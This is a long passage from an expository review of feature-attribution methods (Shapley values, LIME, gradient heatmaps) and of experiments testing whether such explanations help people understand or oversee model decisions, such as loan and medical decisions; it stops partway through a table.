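The bank has records of 30 past applicants. Five had high incomes and six had heavy debts, and heavy debts were equally common in both income groups. The program finds the score with only income known by keeping the applicant's high income and substituting the debts of each of the 30 people in turn. The score is 0.80 for 24 of them and 0.30 for the other six, an average of 0.70. This is the marginal approach, which ignores any link between the inputs it keeps and those it replaces.

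A fixed baseline replaces absent inputs with the values of a single reference case. The conditional approach uses only values that occur alongside the known inputs, so for a high earner it uses only the debts of other high earners. In the first set of records, this makes no difference because debt and income are unrelated. In a second set, four of the five high earners have heavy debts, as do two of the other 25 people. The model and the applicant's score of 0.30 are unchanged.

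| How the method fills in absent inputs | Starting score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, debt unrelated to income | 0.50 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Fixed baseline: ordinary income, light debts | 0.47 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| Fixed baseline: ordinary income, heavy debts | 0.42 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Marginal, most high earners in debt | 0.46 | +0.07 | −0.23 |
| Conditional, most high earners in debt | 0.46 | −0.05 | −0.11 |

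Every row is a correct Shapley calculation, with figures rounded. In the last row, income counts against the applicant because people with high incomes tend to have heavy debts in these records.

Fixed baselines are simple but can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with zero as the baseline for each. A man's gender receives an attribution of 0 if the programmer codes men as 0, and −10 if the programmer codes men as 1, although the model's prediction for him is the same.

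The marginal approach avoids dependence on one reference case, but it runs the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as a very heavy person with a very low body mass index. The conditional approach keeps combinations realistic, but it can credit an input merely for being correlated with others. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a model to predict diabetes progression using only three of ten available inputs. Conditional attributions also gave credit to the other seven. The null player axiom still held, but only for *v(S)*, which depends on the data as well as the model. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness result is meaningless as an argument for any one version, since each version has its own *v(S)*.

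*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither the marginal nor the conditional approach is right in general. The marginal approach suits an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on ethnicity through other inputs may prefer the conditional approach, because it shares credit among correlated features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

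### LIME and image maps

LIME asks how the model behaves near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for text and images as follows:

1. Make many altered versions of the case by randomly removing parts of it, such as words from a text or patches from a photograph.
2. Run the model on each version.
3. Weight each version by its nearness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where *D* is the distance and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
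4. Fit a linear model with a limited number of inputs to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the attributions.

With 5,000 altered versions, explaining one output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees took less than three seconds on a laptop.

The income example has only four versions: both inputs present (0.30), only income (0.70), only debt (0.40) and neither (0.50). If the neighbourhood is very small, the version with neither input has almost no weight, and the fitted line gives attributions of −0.10 for income and −0.40 for debt. If the neighbourhood is so large that all four versions have equal weight, the attributions are +0.05 and −0.25, the same as the Shapley values. The attribution for income changes sign at some size in between. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make this kind of regression return Shapley values for any number of inputs. They criticise LIME for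 choosing its weights by rule of thumb, which means its attributions may not add up to the difference they are meant to explain. But an officer who asks what income did for an applicant with these debts gets a better answer from the small neighbourhood.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line may fit badly even close to the case, and suggest showing users an estimate of how well it fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random choice of altered versions is another source of error.

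Many attribution methods for images use gradients, which measure how fast the model's score changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. The results for all pixels are displayed as a heatmap. Integrated Gradients averages these rates along a path from a baseline, often a black image, to the actual image, and multiplies each average by the pixel's total change. The results add up to the difference between the model's scores for the two images. However, if the baseline is black, a black pixel gets zero even if the model responds to its darkness.

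A heatmap also shows which part of the input matters, but not what about that part matters. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), gives the example of a highlighted T-wave, one of the bumps in each heartbeat's trace. The network might be responding to the wave's height, shape or timing, and *Signal or noise?* notes that this ambiguity makes the map less useful to doctors.

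### Attributions for language models

Language models complicate attribution further because they can give different answers to the same prompt. Naudot and colleagues tested several attribution methods on prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely disease, treating each symptom as a feature. They did not need a background distribution because they could leave a symptom out of the prompt. To calculate *v(S)*, they measured how similar the answer to the shortened prompt was to the answer to the full one.

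The Shapley formula uses the same *v(S)* when calculating different features' attributions, sometimes adding it and sometimes subtracting it. These terms cancel in the total only if *v(S)* is the same each time. Suppose the income and debt model were random and returned 0.70 for income alone during the calculation for income but 0.64 during the calculation for debt. Income would still receive +0.05, but debt would receive −0.22, and the bars would add up to −0.17 instead of −0.20.

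Naudot and colleagues worked out which axioms each method satisfies when outputs are random. They left out additivity, which their application never uses.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with a new run each time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values with stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window (only neighbouring features vary together) | No | No | Yes |
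| Leave-one-out (remove each feature once) | No | Yes | Yes |

With new runs, symmetry and the null player axiom hold only in a weak sense. Two symptoms are guaranteed equal attributions if their measured effects are equal in every set, but randomness in the model's answers makes equal measured effects unlikely, even for symptoms that the model treats as interchangeable. The same randomness means that an irrelevant symptom will usually get a small bar instead of none.

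If the program stores the first answer for each set and reuses it, all three axioms hold. But the bars then depend on which answers the model happened to give first, and Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the system is less random than it is. Averaging several runs for each set makes the bars steadier but doesn't guarantee that they add up.

The number of model runs matters more here than for a credit model. With ten symptoms, storing answers takes 1,024 runs, and leave-one-out takes 11. In tests with four to ten symptoms, the stored-answer method was most consistently close to Shapley values calculated with new runs, while leave-one-out fluctuated. These tests show how well the shortcuts approximate Shapley values, but they don't show that a doctor who reads the chart will understand the model better.

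### Why charts disagree

For one applicant and one model, income has now received attributions of +0.05, +0.11, −0.12 and −0.10, all calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace most such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, including how to define a feature's absence, which case to use as the reference, and how large a neighbourhood counts as local. They think it usually makes little sense to ask which chart is correct, because the charts measure different quantities.

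Attribution methods often give conflicting explanations in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the features are in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values on data about credit, fraud and other risks. Two versions that sample absent inputs from past cases, regardless of the inputs present, gave largely similar rankings, but a version that replaces absent inputs with zero gave quite different ones. The choice of version affected analysts' confidence but not their accuracy.

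The same attribution method can give different maps for models that work equally well. *Signal or noise?* compared several networks trained on the same heart recordings, changing only the random starting point. All were accurate, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. Each map may be faithful to its own network, because equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of a recording, but a doctor can't treat any one map as a finding about the heart.

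An engineer who knows the options can choose a method that fits the question, but a loan officer usually sees one chart, based on a comparison someone else chose. The chart should at least have a label stating the comparison, such as "compared with the average applicant". Without that label, the officer can't know that a comparison with other heavily indebted applicants would have reversed the bar for income. Sarpong and Commey note that people can also make attributions misleading on purpose.

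### When attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the misleading sign in the income example is part of a general problem. They consider a user who sees an attribution and wants to know how the model would respond if one feature of the case changed. Their main theorem applies under these conditions:

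- The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between this score and the average score over the background.
- The method is linear. If the model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own.
- The feature can take a continuous range of values, and the background includes some outside the range that the user is asking about.
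- The model could be any member of a flexible family, one that can combine the behaviour in question with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

SHAP, in its usual marginal form, and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Methods with these two properties can't reliably show whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score, or whether the score responds to nearby changes in the feature at all. Suppose a user has a rule for reading the attributions that is right at least 70% of the time for every model in which a higher income would raise the score. For some model in which a higher income would lower the score, the rule will be right at most 30% of the time. The user could do as well by ignoring the attributions and randomly guessing "raise" 70% of the time.

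The proof works because a bar depends on the model's behaviour far from the case. Suppose a model uses only income. It gives an applicant who earns €30,000 a score of 0.50, and would give a slightly higher score for a slightly higher income. Half of the background earns €20,000 and scores 0.40, and the other half earns €60,000. If the model gives the higher earners 0.90, the background average is 0.65 and the bar for the applicant's income is −0.15. If it gives them 0.20, the average is 0.30 and the bar is +0.20. A small rise in income would help the applicant under either model, but the bars have opposite signs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the case and any size of bar, some model in the family has that behaviour and that bar.

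This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that every attribution is useless, and a user who knows more about the model can infer more. If the model is linear, for example, attributions recover its behaviour exactly. Many credit models are collections of decision trees, whose scores change in steps, so they don't strictly meet the theorem's conditions. But the income and debt model doesn't meet them either, and its chart is still misleading.

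Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions are more reliable on real models than in the worst case. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and measured how well attributions predicted the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because the tests involved only small changes to the case being explained. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

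A simple alternative is to change the input and run the model again. The officer needs only one extra run to learn what the model would do if the applicant's high income were an ordinary one. The score rises from 0.30 to 0.42, so the high income was hurting the applicant. Questions about a range of values take more runs. If the model's score can't change faster than a known rate, enough random trials will detect almost any sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten features varied together, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so questions about one feature take far fewer runs.

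The European court suggested that it might be enough to tell a refused customer how different data would have changed the result, and direct queries can provide that information. They can also help the officer check whether a recent job change affected the decision. A bank could support such queries by letting officers edit a copy of the form and see the new score. Premise 5 is therefore true only if the "grounds" of an output are shares of its difference from a chosen background. If the grounds include what the model would have done with other facts, a complete and linear attribution doesn't generally provide them.

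### The model and the world

Querying the model directly still only gives overseers information about the model. They also want to know about the applicant, and an attribution chart can lead them to conclusions that even a perfect description of the model wouldn't support.

A feature can receive a large attribution even if it reveals nothing about the outcome on its own. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but equally common at all ages. Because blood pressure also depends on age, a good model compares a patient's blood pressure with what is normal for their age. Age then receives an attribution, and a doctor who knows that age alone does not predict the disease might reject a sound diagnosis. Haufe and colleagues report that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and several other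 methods all assign importance to such features.

The chart is accurate because the model does use age, so the mistake is in the doctor's inference. But Ribeiro and colleagues want users to make that inference. In their medical example, a doctor uses prior knowledge of symptoms to decide whether to trust a diagnosis of flu. The same problem affects checks for discrimination. A bar for gender may mean that the model penalises women, or that it uses gender to correct another measurement. With a conditional background, a bar for gender may also appear when the model doesn't use gender.

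Attributions also don't identify the causes of the outcome a model predicts. When a method replaces an applicant's income with another value, it changes only the model's input. The new score doesn't show whether a pay rise would make this person more likely to repay. Similarly, Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may rely on a symptom to predict a disease, but treating the symptom won't necessarily cure the disease.

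Feature attributions sometimes measure evidence about the world. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that Shapley values match the evidence each feature provides about default if three conditions hold: the model's probabilities are the true ones, absent features are filled in from the conditional distribution, and the method averages probabilities before converting them to log odds (a scale on which separate pieces of evidence add up). A bank can meet the second and third conditions by its choice of method. It can't assume the first, because the loan officer is there to catch the model's errors.

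A user cannot tell from an attribution alone whether the score it explains is right. If the model wrongly gives a reliable applicant 0.30, the bars add up to −0.20, the difference from the average score, just as they would for someone who is going to default. The officer has to compare the bars with other knowledge to find the error. This is easiest when the model relies on something obviously irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted online discussion group messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It was 94% accurate on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. A loan chart lists income, debts and time in a job, which a sensible model would also use, so the chart for a wrong score may look reasonable.

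## Experiments on whether attributions help users understand a model

People may learn more from an attribution chart than the mathematics guarantees, because they bring their own knowledge to it, or they may learn less because they misread it. Researchers have tested this mainly by asking users to predict what a model will do, choose the better of two models, or judge whether a model is fit for use. Most participants were students or paid online workers with no experience of reviewing decisions.

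### Predicting a model's output

An experiment that shows people an attribution and asks what the model decided may only test whether they can add up the attribution's values. With SHAP, users can work out the decision by adding up the bars, without learning anything about the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that three earlier studies explained the same cases that participants had to predict.

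Hase and Bansal's own test avoids this. Participants first studied 16 cases with the model's outputs but no explanations, then predicted its outputs for new cases. Next they saw the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted again. Hase and Bansal balanced the new cases between ones the model got right and ones it got wrong, so that nobody could score well just by working out the true answer. In a second task, participants saw a case and the model's output, then predicted its output for an edited version of the case.

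Thirty-two undergraduates gave more than 2,100 answers. When the model used personal records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, participants answered correctly about 70.7% of the time without explanations, and LIME raised this by 11.3 points. When the model judged whether film reviews were positive, participants answered correctly 62.7% of the time without explanations, and LIME raised this by one point, which could easily be due to chance.

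The income result is encouraging but weak. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20 points, and it was the only significant result among ten comparisons (five kinds of explanation on two kinds of data). If no explanation had worked, ten independent comparisons would have had a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. Participants gave high ratings to a combination of LIME with three other explanations, but it improved their predictions about income by only 0.3 points. In general, their ratings did not predict which explanations helped them.

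*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how people reason from feature attributions shown as bars. It tested 335 online participants on three models with five inputs each. After ten training cases with feedback, participants who had trained with attributions predicted the model's outputs on further cases, both with and without the bars on screen. A comparison group never saw the bars.

| What the model predicted | Bars on screen | Bars removed after training | Never saw bars |
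|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85.8% | 79.7% | 68.4% |
| Forest type | 94.7% | 56.6% | 58.0% |
| Wine quality | 83.8% | 66.7% | 61.3% |

Interviews suggest that attributions helped so much in the first column because participants could work out the answer by adding up the bars. When Rawshan and colleagues had earlier asked 20 students to think aloud during the same task, all those who saw attributions roughly added up the bars for each answer and picked the larger total. Other online participants saw bars that showed how important each feature was but not which way it pushed the output. On the forest data, they got only 61.7% right. Most of the benefit there came from the directions of the bars, which together nearly give away the answer. A loan officer can already see the model's score, so being able to reconstruct it doesn't help.

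Testing people after the attributions are removed gives a better measure of what they learned about the model. Rawshan and colleagues describe a general trend of lasting benefit, but in their detailed tests they found no significant difference, for any of the three models, between people trained with attributions and people who never saw any. The tests could have missed a moderate benefit, since only about one participant in seven was in the comparison group.

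Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of a person who judges a new case by recalling old ones, to work out which strategies the online participants used. Each remembered case counts in proportion to e^(−αd)/√t, where *d* is how different it is from the new case, *t* is the time since the person saw it, and α is how sensitive the person is to differences. A case seen four times as long ago counts half as much. By this analysis, between 32% and 65% of participants, depending on the model, kept trying to add up the bars from memory after the bars were removed. The rest went back to watching a few features, as people do without explanations. In simulations, extra training cases improved predictions made without bars but did not affect predictions made with them. This would happen if people who can see the bars add them up instead of learning, but nobody has yet tested the simulated result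 on real people.

### An exact explanation and an odd apartment

LIME and SHAP explain a complex model without showing its inner workings, so if they don't help users, the explanation could be at fault. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by using a model simple enough to show in full. It priced New York apartments at $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. Each feature's term in this formula is exactly what that feature adds to the price, whatever the other features are, which is about as good as an attribution can get.

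Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, some participants used a different model, with eight features, that gave the same rounded predictions as the first for almost every apartment.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, then saw its prediction and estimated the real price. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, behind even people who saw no formula. But on ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its formula, although everyone would have done better on average by copying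 the model.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000. Anyone reading the formula could see that the two extra bathrooms added $700,000, yet people who saw a formula corrected the price less than people who didn't.

The second experiment repeated this result with prices a tenth as high. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth tested a possible reason by showing some participants a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the message, the formula again made people worse at correcting the model. Those who got it corrected the model more, and the formula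 no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the unusual combination, which everyone could see in the list of inputs.

In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the two-feature formula gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions after some practice, even though they had not yet seen its prediction for the apartment they were pricing. They had apparently begun to price apartments the way the model did. This shows that they understood the model well, but it could also make them worse at checking it, because they may come to share its mistakes.

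### Choosing the better of two models

An agency buying a system may have to choose between models, and attributions might show which one relies on sensible features. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports an experiment in which 796 online participants each faced ten such choices. The experiment included a placebo explanation, which looks real but carries no information about the model.

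Each screen showed a past Airbnb listing with its known price, two models' predictions and errors, and, for each model, a bar chart of the features it weighted most heavily. Participants chose the model they expected to be more accurate on new listings. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. The New York model was always the correct choice because it did better when the researchers tested both on New York listings. They had tuned the models so that the Los Angeles one scored higher during development, so anyone who relied on those scores would have chosen the wrong model.

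One group saw SHAP charts. Two others saw the weights of simple linear models built with ridge and lasso regression. The placebo group saw random numbers in the same style of chart. Some participants in each group got "dense" data with 19 numerical features, and the rest got "sparse" data with eight more features, most of them categories such as room type.

| Correct choices | Dense data | Sparse data | Both |
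|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |

Participants shown SHAP charts scored 61.6%, only 6.8 points more than the placebo group, who saw random bars. Without the placebo group, the charts would have seemed to add 11.6 points, because guessing was expected to score 50%. On the sparse data, where SHAP looked best, participants with SHAP charts beat guessing by 19.5 points, and the placebo group beat it by more than half that much.

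Random bars can't have helped anyone identify the better model. Dinu and colleagues suggest that placebo participants chose the model with the smaller error on the listing they were shown. That rule gives the right answer in five of the ten dense comparisons and six of the ten sparse ones, close to the placebo group's accuracy of 49.5% and 60.2%. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that the model with the smaller error would not always be the better one. They call their explanation speculation, and testing it would take another experiment, perhaps one that hides the errors.

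A group shown only the model's predictions could have exposed the same shortcut. A placebo chart with random bars also controls for the effects of seeing any chart, such as taking longer to decide or feeling more confident. If people choose equally well with real and random bars, the information in the real bars isn't helping them.

SHAP's lead over the linear models may be weak evidence for SHAP, because the gap in accuracy between the two models being compared differed between the groups. On the sparse data, the two models behind the SHAP charts had test scores of 0.65 and 0.29, while the ridge models scored 0.61 and 0.46. On the dense data, the two ridge models were almost equally accurate (0.448 and 0.440). The SHAP group may therefore have had the easier choice. The comparison with the placebo would have the same weakness if the placebo group's models were closer in accuracy than SHAP's.

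The choice of listing also strongly affected whether participants answered correctly. Dinu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gave each participant an ability and each listing a difficulty. Even at the low end of their estimate, a typical difference in difficulty between listings raised a 50% chance of a correct answer to 64%. They found no evidence that the number of bars on the chart made a difference.

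These results are hard to apply to public decisions. Most people have some idea of what makes a holiday rental expensive, but few know what predicts benefit fraud. Every listing also came with its true price, whereas a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. And an overseer who reviews one recommendation at a time has no second model for comparison. Dinu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only whether novices could identify the more accurate of two models from ranked features. The method does carry over, since a trial with loan officers or benefits staff could use a placebo in the same way.

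### Recognising a faulty model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal-recognition software. They saw pictures of dogs, the breed a model assigned to each, and heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to the model. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One model was sound. The researchers had deliberately introduced faults into the others, such as wrong labels in the training data or a reliance on the background of the picture.

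Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 for the three kinds of heatmap. But most said they rejected it because the breeds were wrong, and the heatmaps played little part. In a separate computational test, Adebayo and colleagues found that a mislabelled training picture gets much the same heatmap as it would with the right label, so even a careful reader of heatmaps would have had little evidence of this fault.

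Heatmaps should be especially good at revealing that a model relies on the background. In the computational tests, the researchers put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo, and the heatmaps highlighted the backgrounds. In the study with people, most participants who rated the background-reliant model said that the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected. Even so, they didn't clearly reject the model, and many were unsure what to conclude from the heatmap. The median ratings for the three kinds of heatmap, the third being Integrated Gradients, were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model.

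The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it doesn't show whether adding heatmaps to the labels helped. Adebayo and colleagues also suggest that participants may have relied on the labels because dog breeds are familiar. Loan officers and fraud investigators can't tell from looking at an application that "will default" is the wrong label, so they lack the clue that worked best in this experiment.

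The background was also easy to notice once a heatmap highlighted it. Adebayo and colleagues instead studied irrelevant signals that the user doesn't know to look for, and concluded in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) that explanations may not help users detect them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues found in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) that data scientists misread attribution tools too, so technical training is not a reliable protection.

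### Why predicting a model differs from deciding well

A user who can predict a model perfectly may still not know when to overrule it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that used the same pictures of food and the same simulated AI, which judged whether a meal's fat content was above a certain level. In one, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation.

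One kind of explanation showed four pictures of similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. Neither was a feature attribution. On the prediction task, people answered 64% of questions correctly with each kind, so that task alone gave no reason to prefer either.

When people made real decisions and the AI was wrong, they still decided correctly 63% of the time if they saw similar meals, compared with 48% if they saw ingredients. When the AI was right, the figures were close (78% and 81%). Participants' preferences were also a poor guide to which explanation helped them decide. On the prediction task, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals, but among those making real decisions, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though it left them worse at catching the AI's errors. Each participant saw only three errors with each kind of explanation,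 but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They think the two tasks differ because of attention. People who have to predict what an AI will do must study its explanation, whereas people making a decision can skim or ignore it, and often will. Asking people to think aloud may similarly make them think harder than they otherwise would. This is a reason for some caution about the interviews in *CoAX*, although the study's online participants, who worked silently, seemed to use the same strategies.

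Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue that the gap would remain even if people paid full attention. An explanation calculated only from the model can help people predict the model's output, but they need some knowledge of their own to judge whether that output is right. In the paper's example, an alien who knows no human language sorts articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of letters with the sports category, but can't tell whether it should.

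Someone who knows the subject can use an explanation to judge whether a feature should count at all and whether it pushes the result in a sensible direction. The loan officer who discounts the attribution for short employment is questioning the direction of that feature's effect.

To test how much such knowledge matters, Chen, Feng and colleagues asked 242 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000, given the person's age and education, a model's prediction, and a highlight on the feature that mattered more to the model. For some participants, the features were labelled only "feature A" and "feature B". These participants agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who could see what the features were. Deferring was reasonable, since someone who knows nothing about a task can do no better than follow the model.

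Among those who saw the real labels, 70 people believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with the model at these rates:

| | Education highlighted | Age highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted the income they would expect from the person's education | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| Model predicted the opposite | 22.1% | 25.0% |

Highlighting the "wrong" feature lowered agreement by seven points when the prediction was the expected one. The prediction itself had a much larger effect. Agreement fell by more than 58 points when the prediction contradicted what participants already believed, whichever feature the model highlighted. Participants seem mostly to have compared the model's answer with their own and used its explanation only for small adjustments. Whether that leads to good decisions depends on how often their own answers are right. The experiment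 could not measure this because it recorded only agreement.

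## Experiments on whether attributions help users judge recommendations

Counting how often people agree with a model doesn't show whether they agree only when it is right. Most experiments that have checked people's decisions against known answers have found that explanations leave accuracy about the same, and several suggest that explanations make people more likely to accept bad advice. A few have found clear improvements, and researchers disagree about why.

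### Little change in accuracy

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), 300 online participants made 50 yes-or-no predictions each. Half predicted whether people in US census data had high incomes, and half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, using records from COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk. For each task, one group worked without a model, one saw a model's prediction, and one saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was an "anchor", a rule listing the feature values that settled the model's prediction whatever the other features were. Like attributions, anchors pick out the features that mattered, but they don't give each one a numerical score.

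On the income task, the model was right about 84% of the time, and people who saw its predictions were more accurate than people who worked alone. Adding explanations made no significant further difference. On the reoffending task, people working alone were right 63.7% of the time and the model 69%, but neither its predictions nor the explanations significantly improved people's accuracy. Participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to spot errors, but explanations didn't significantly improve it. Of the 50 people who saw only predictions about reoffending, 10 were more accurate than the model, compared with three of the 50 who also saw explanations. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. Alufaisan and colleagues planned the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small benefit or harm.

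*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study of a task closer to the loan officer's job. In it, 121 lay people decided on 12 peer-to-peer loan applications, using six inputs such as income, credit score and interest rate. The recommendation was right for eight applications and wrong for four. People who saw only the recommendation decided correctly 65.9% of the time and rejected 38.0% of the wrong recommendations. People who also saw how important each input was to the model decided correctly 66.9% of the time and rejected 37.5% of the wrong recommendations. Accepting every recommendation would have been correct 66.7% of the time.

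The importance scores in that study described the model as a whole, so they were the same for every applicant and couldn't reveal anything odd about a particular case. But explanations of individual cases did no better in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020). Participants predicted the consensus on whether a social media post was toxic, with advice from an unreliable model. Attributions had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how often they agreed with the model. They did somewhat change which errors people made, and they reduced the mental effort of the task, which a moderator with hundreds of posts to review might welcome.

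### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Accuracy can also stay level because explanations make people accept more recommendations, both right and wrong. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the sentiment of texts and answer logic questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were, so they couldn't gain much by deferring to it. According to Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explanations in such settings, even those written by humans, seem to increase reliance on recommendations whether they are right or wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' study, people and the AI together outperformed either alone, but Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, note that this also happened when people saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence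 in it.

Lai and Tan (2019) reported a more favourable result in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. Participants identified deceptive reviews better when they saw explanations with the model's predictions than when they saw the predictions alone. But the model was far more accurate than the participants, and Fok and Weld observe that even with explanations, people did not do better than the model alone. Jakubik and colleagues report that participants followed the recommendations significantly more often when they saw explanations, even ones with random content. Random content can't help anyone recognise a deceptive review, so at least part of the improvement probably came from participants deferring more often to the more accurate model.

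Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested explanations with a model that was right only half the time. The original model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to produce enough clear errors. They asked 200 online participants whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with a recommendation. For 102 of them, the recommendation came with a SHAP explanation. On average, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice about once in the 12 cases, and corrected a wrong answer after right advice 0.6 times.

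Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can encourage overreliance. Participants who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people with those attitudes followed wrong advice more often. The researchers couldn't randomly assign these attitudes, but they did randomly assign the SHAP explanation, and its correlation with following wrong advice was only 0.105. That is about 0.3 extra harmful changes of mind per person over 12 cars, which could well be chance with 200 people. The correlation with helpful changes was 0.039. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that SHAP did harm and no evidence that it helped.

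Results for images are also discouraging. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested heatmaps on people classifying photographs with an AI's help. The heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar pictures from the training data. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the AI alone, but people without heatmaps might also have done worse than the AI. Proxy metrics, which score an explanation without observing any users, correlated poorly with how well people and the AI performed together, so a developer can't assume that a high-scoring method will help users.

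### Circuit boards, X-rays and job applicants

The strongest favourable evidence comes from people doing their own jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. All of them saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap showing where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. Workers with heatmaps found 93.0% of the defects, compared with 82.0% for those without, and took no longer to decide.

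The same researchers then asked 113 radiologists in the United States to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on X-rays with lesions and on those without, from 79.1% to 83.8%. The group with heatmaps and the group without both found 90.4% of the lesions. The gain came entirely from a drop in false alarms, from about 14 to about 10 of the 43 clear X-rays.

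Splitting the results by whether the machine was right shows how the two improvements differed. The loan study by Jakubik and colleagues is included for comparison, with acceptance rates calculated from its published accuracies.

| | Right recommendations accepted: without explanation | With explanation | Wrong recommendations rejected: without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
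| Circuit boards | 93.5% | 98.6% | 86.4% | 96.9% |
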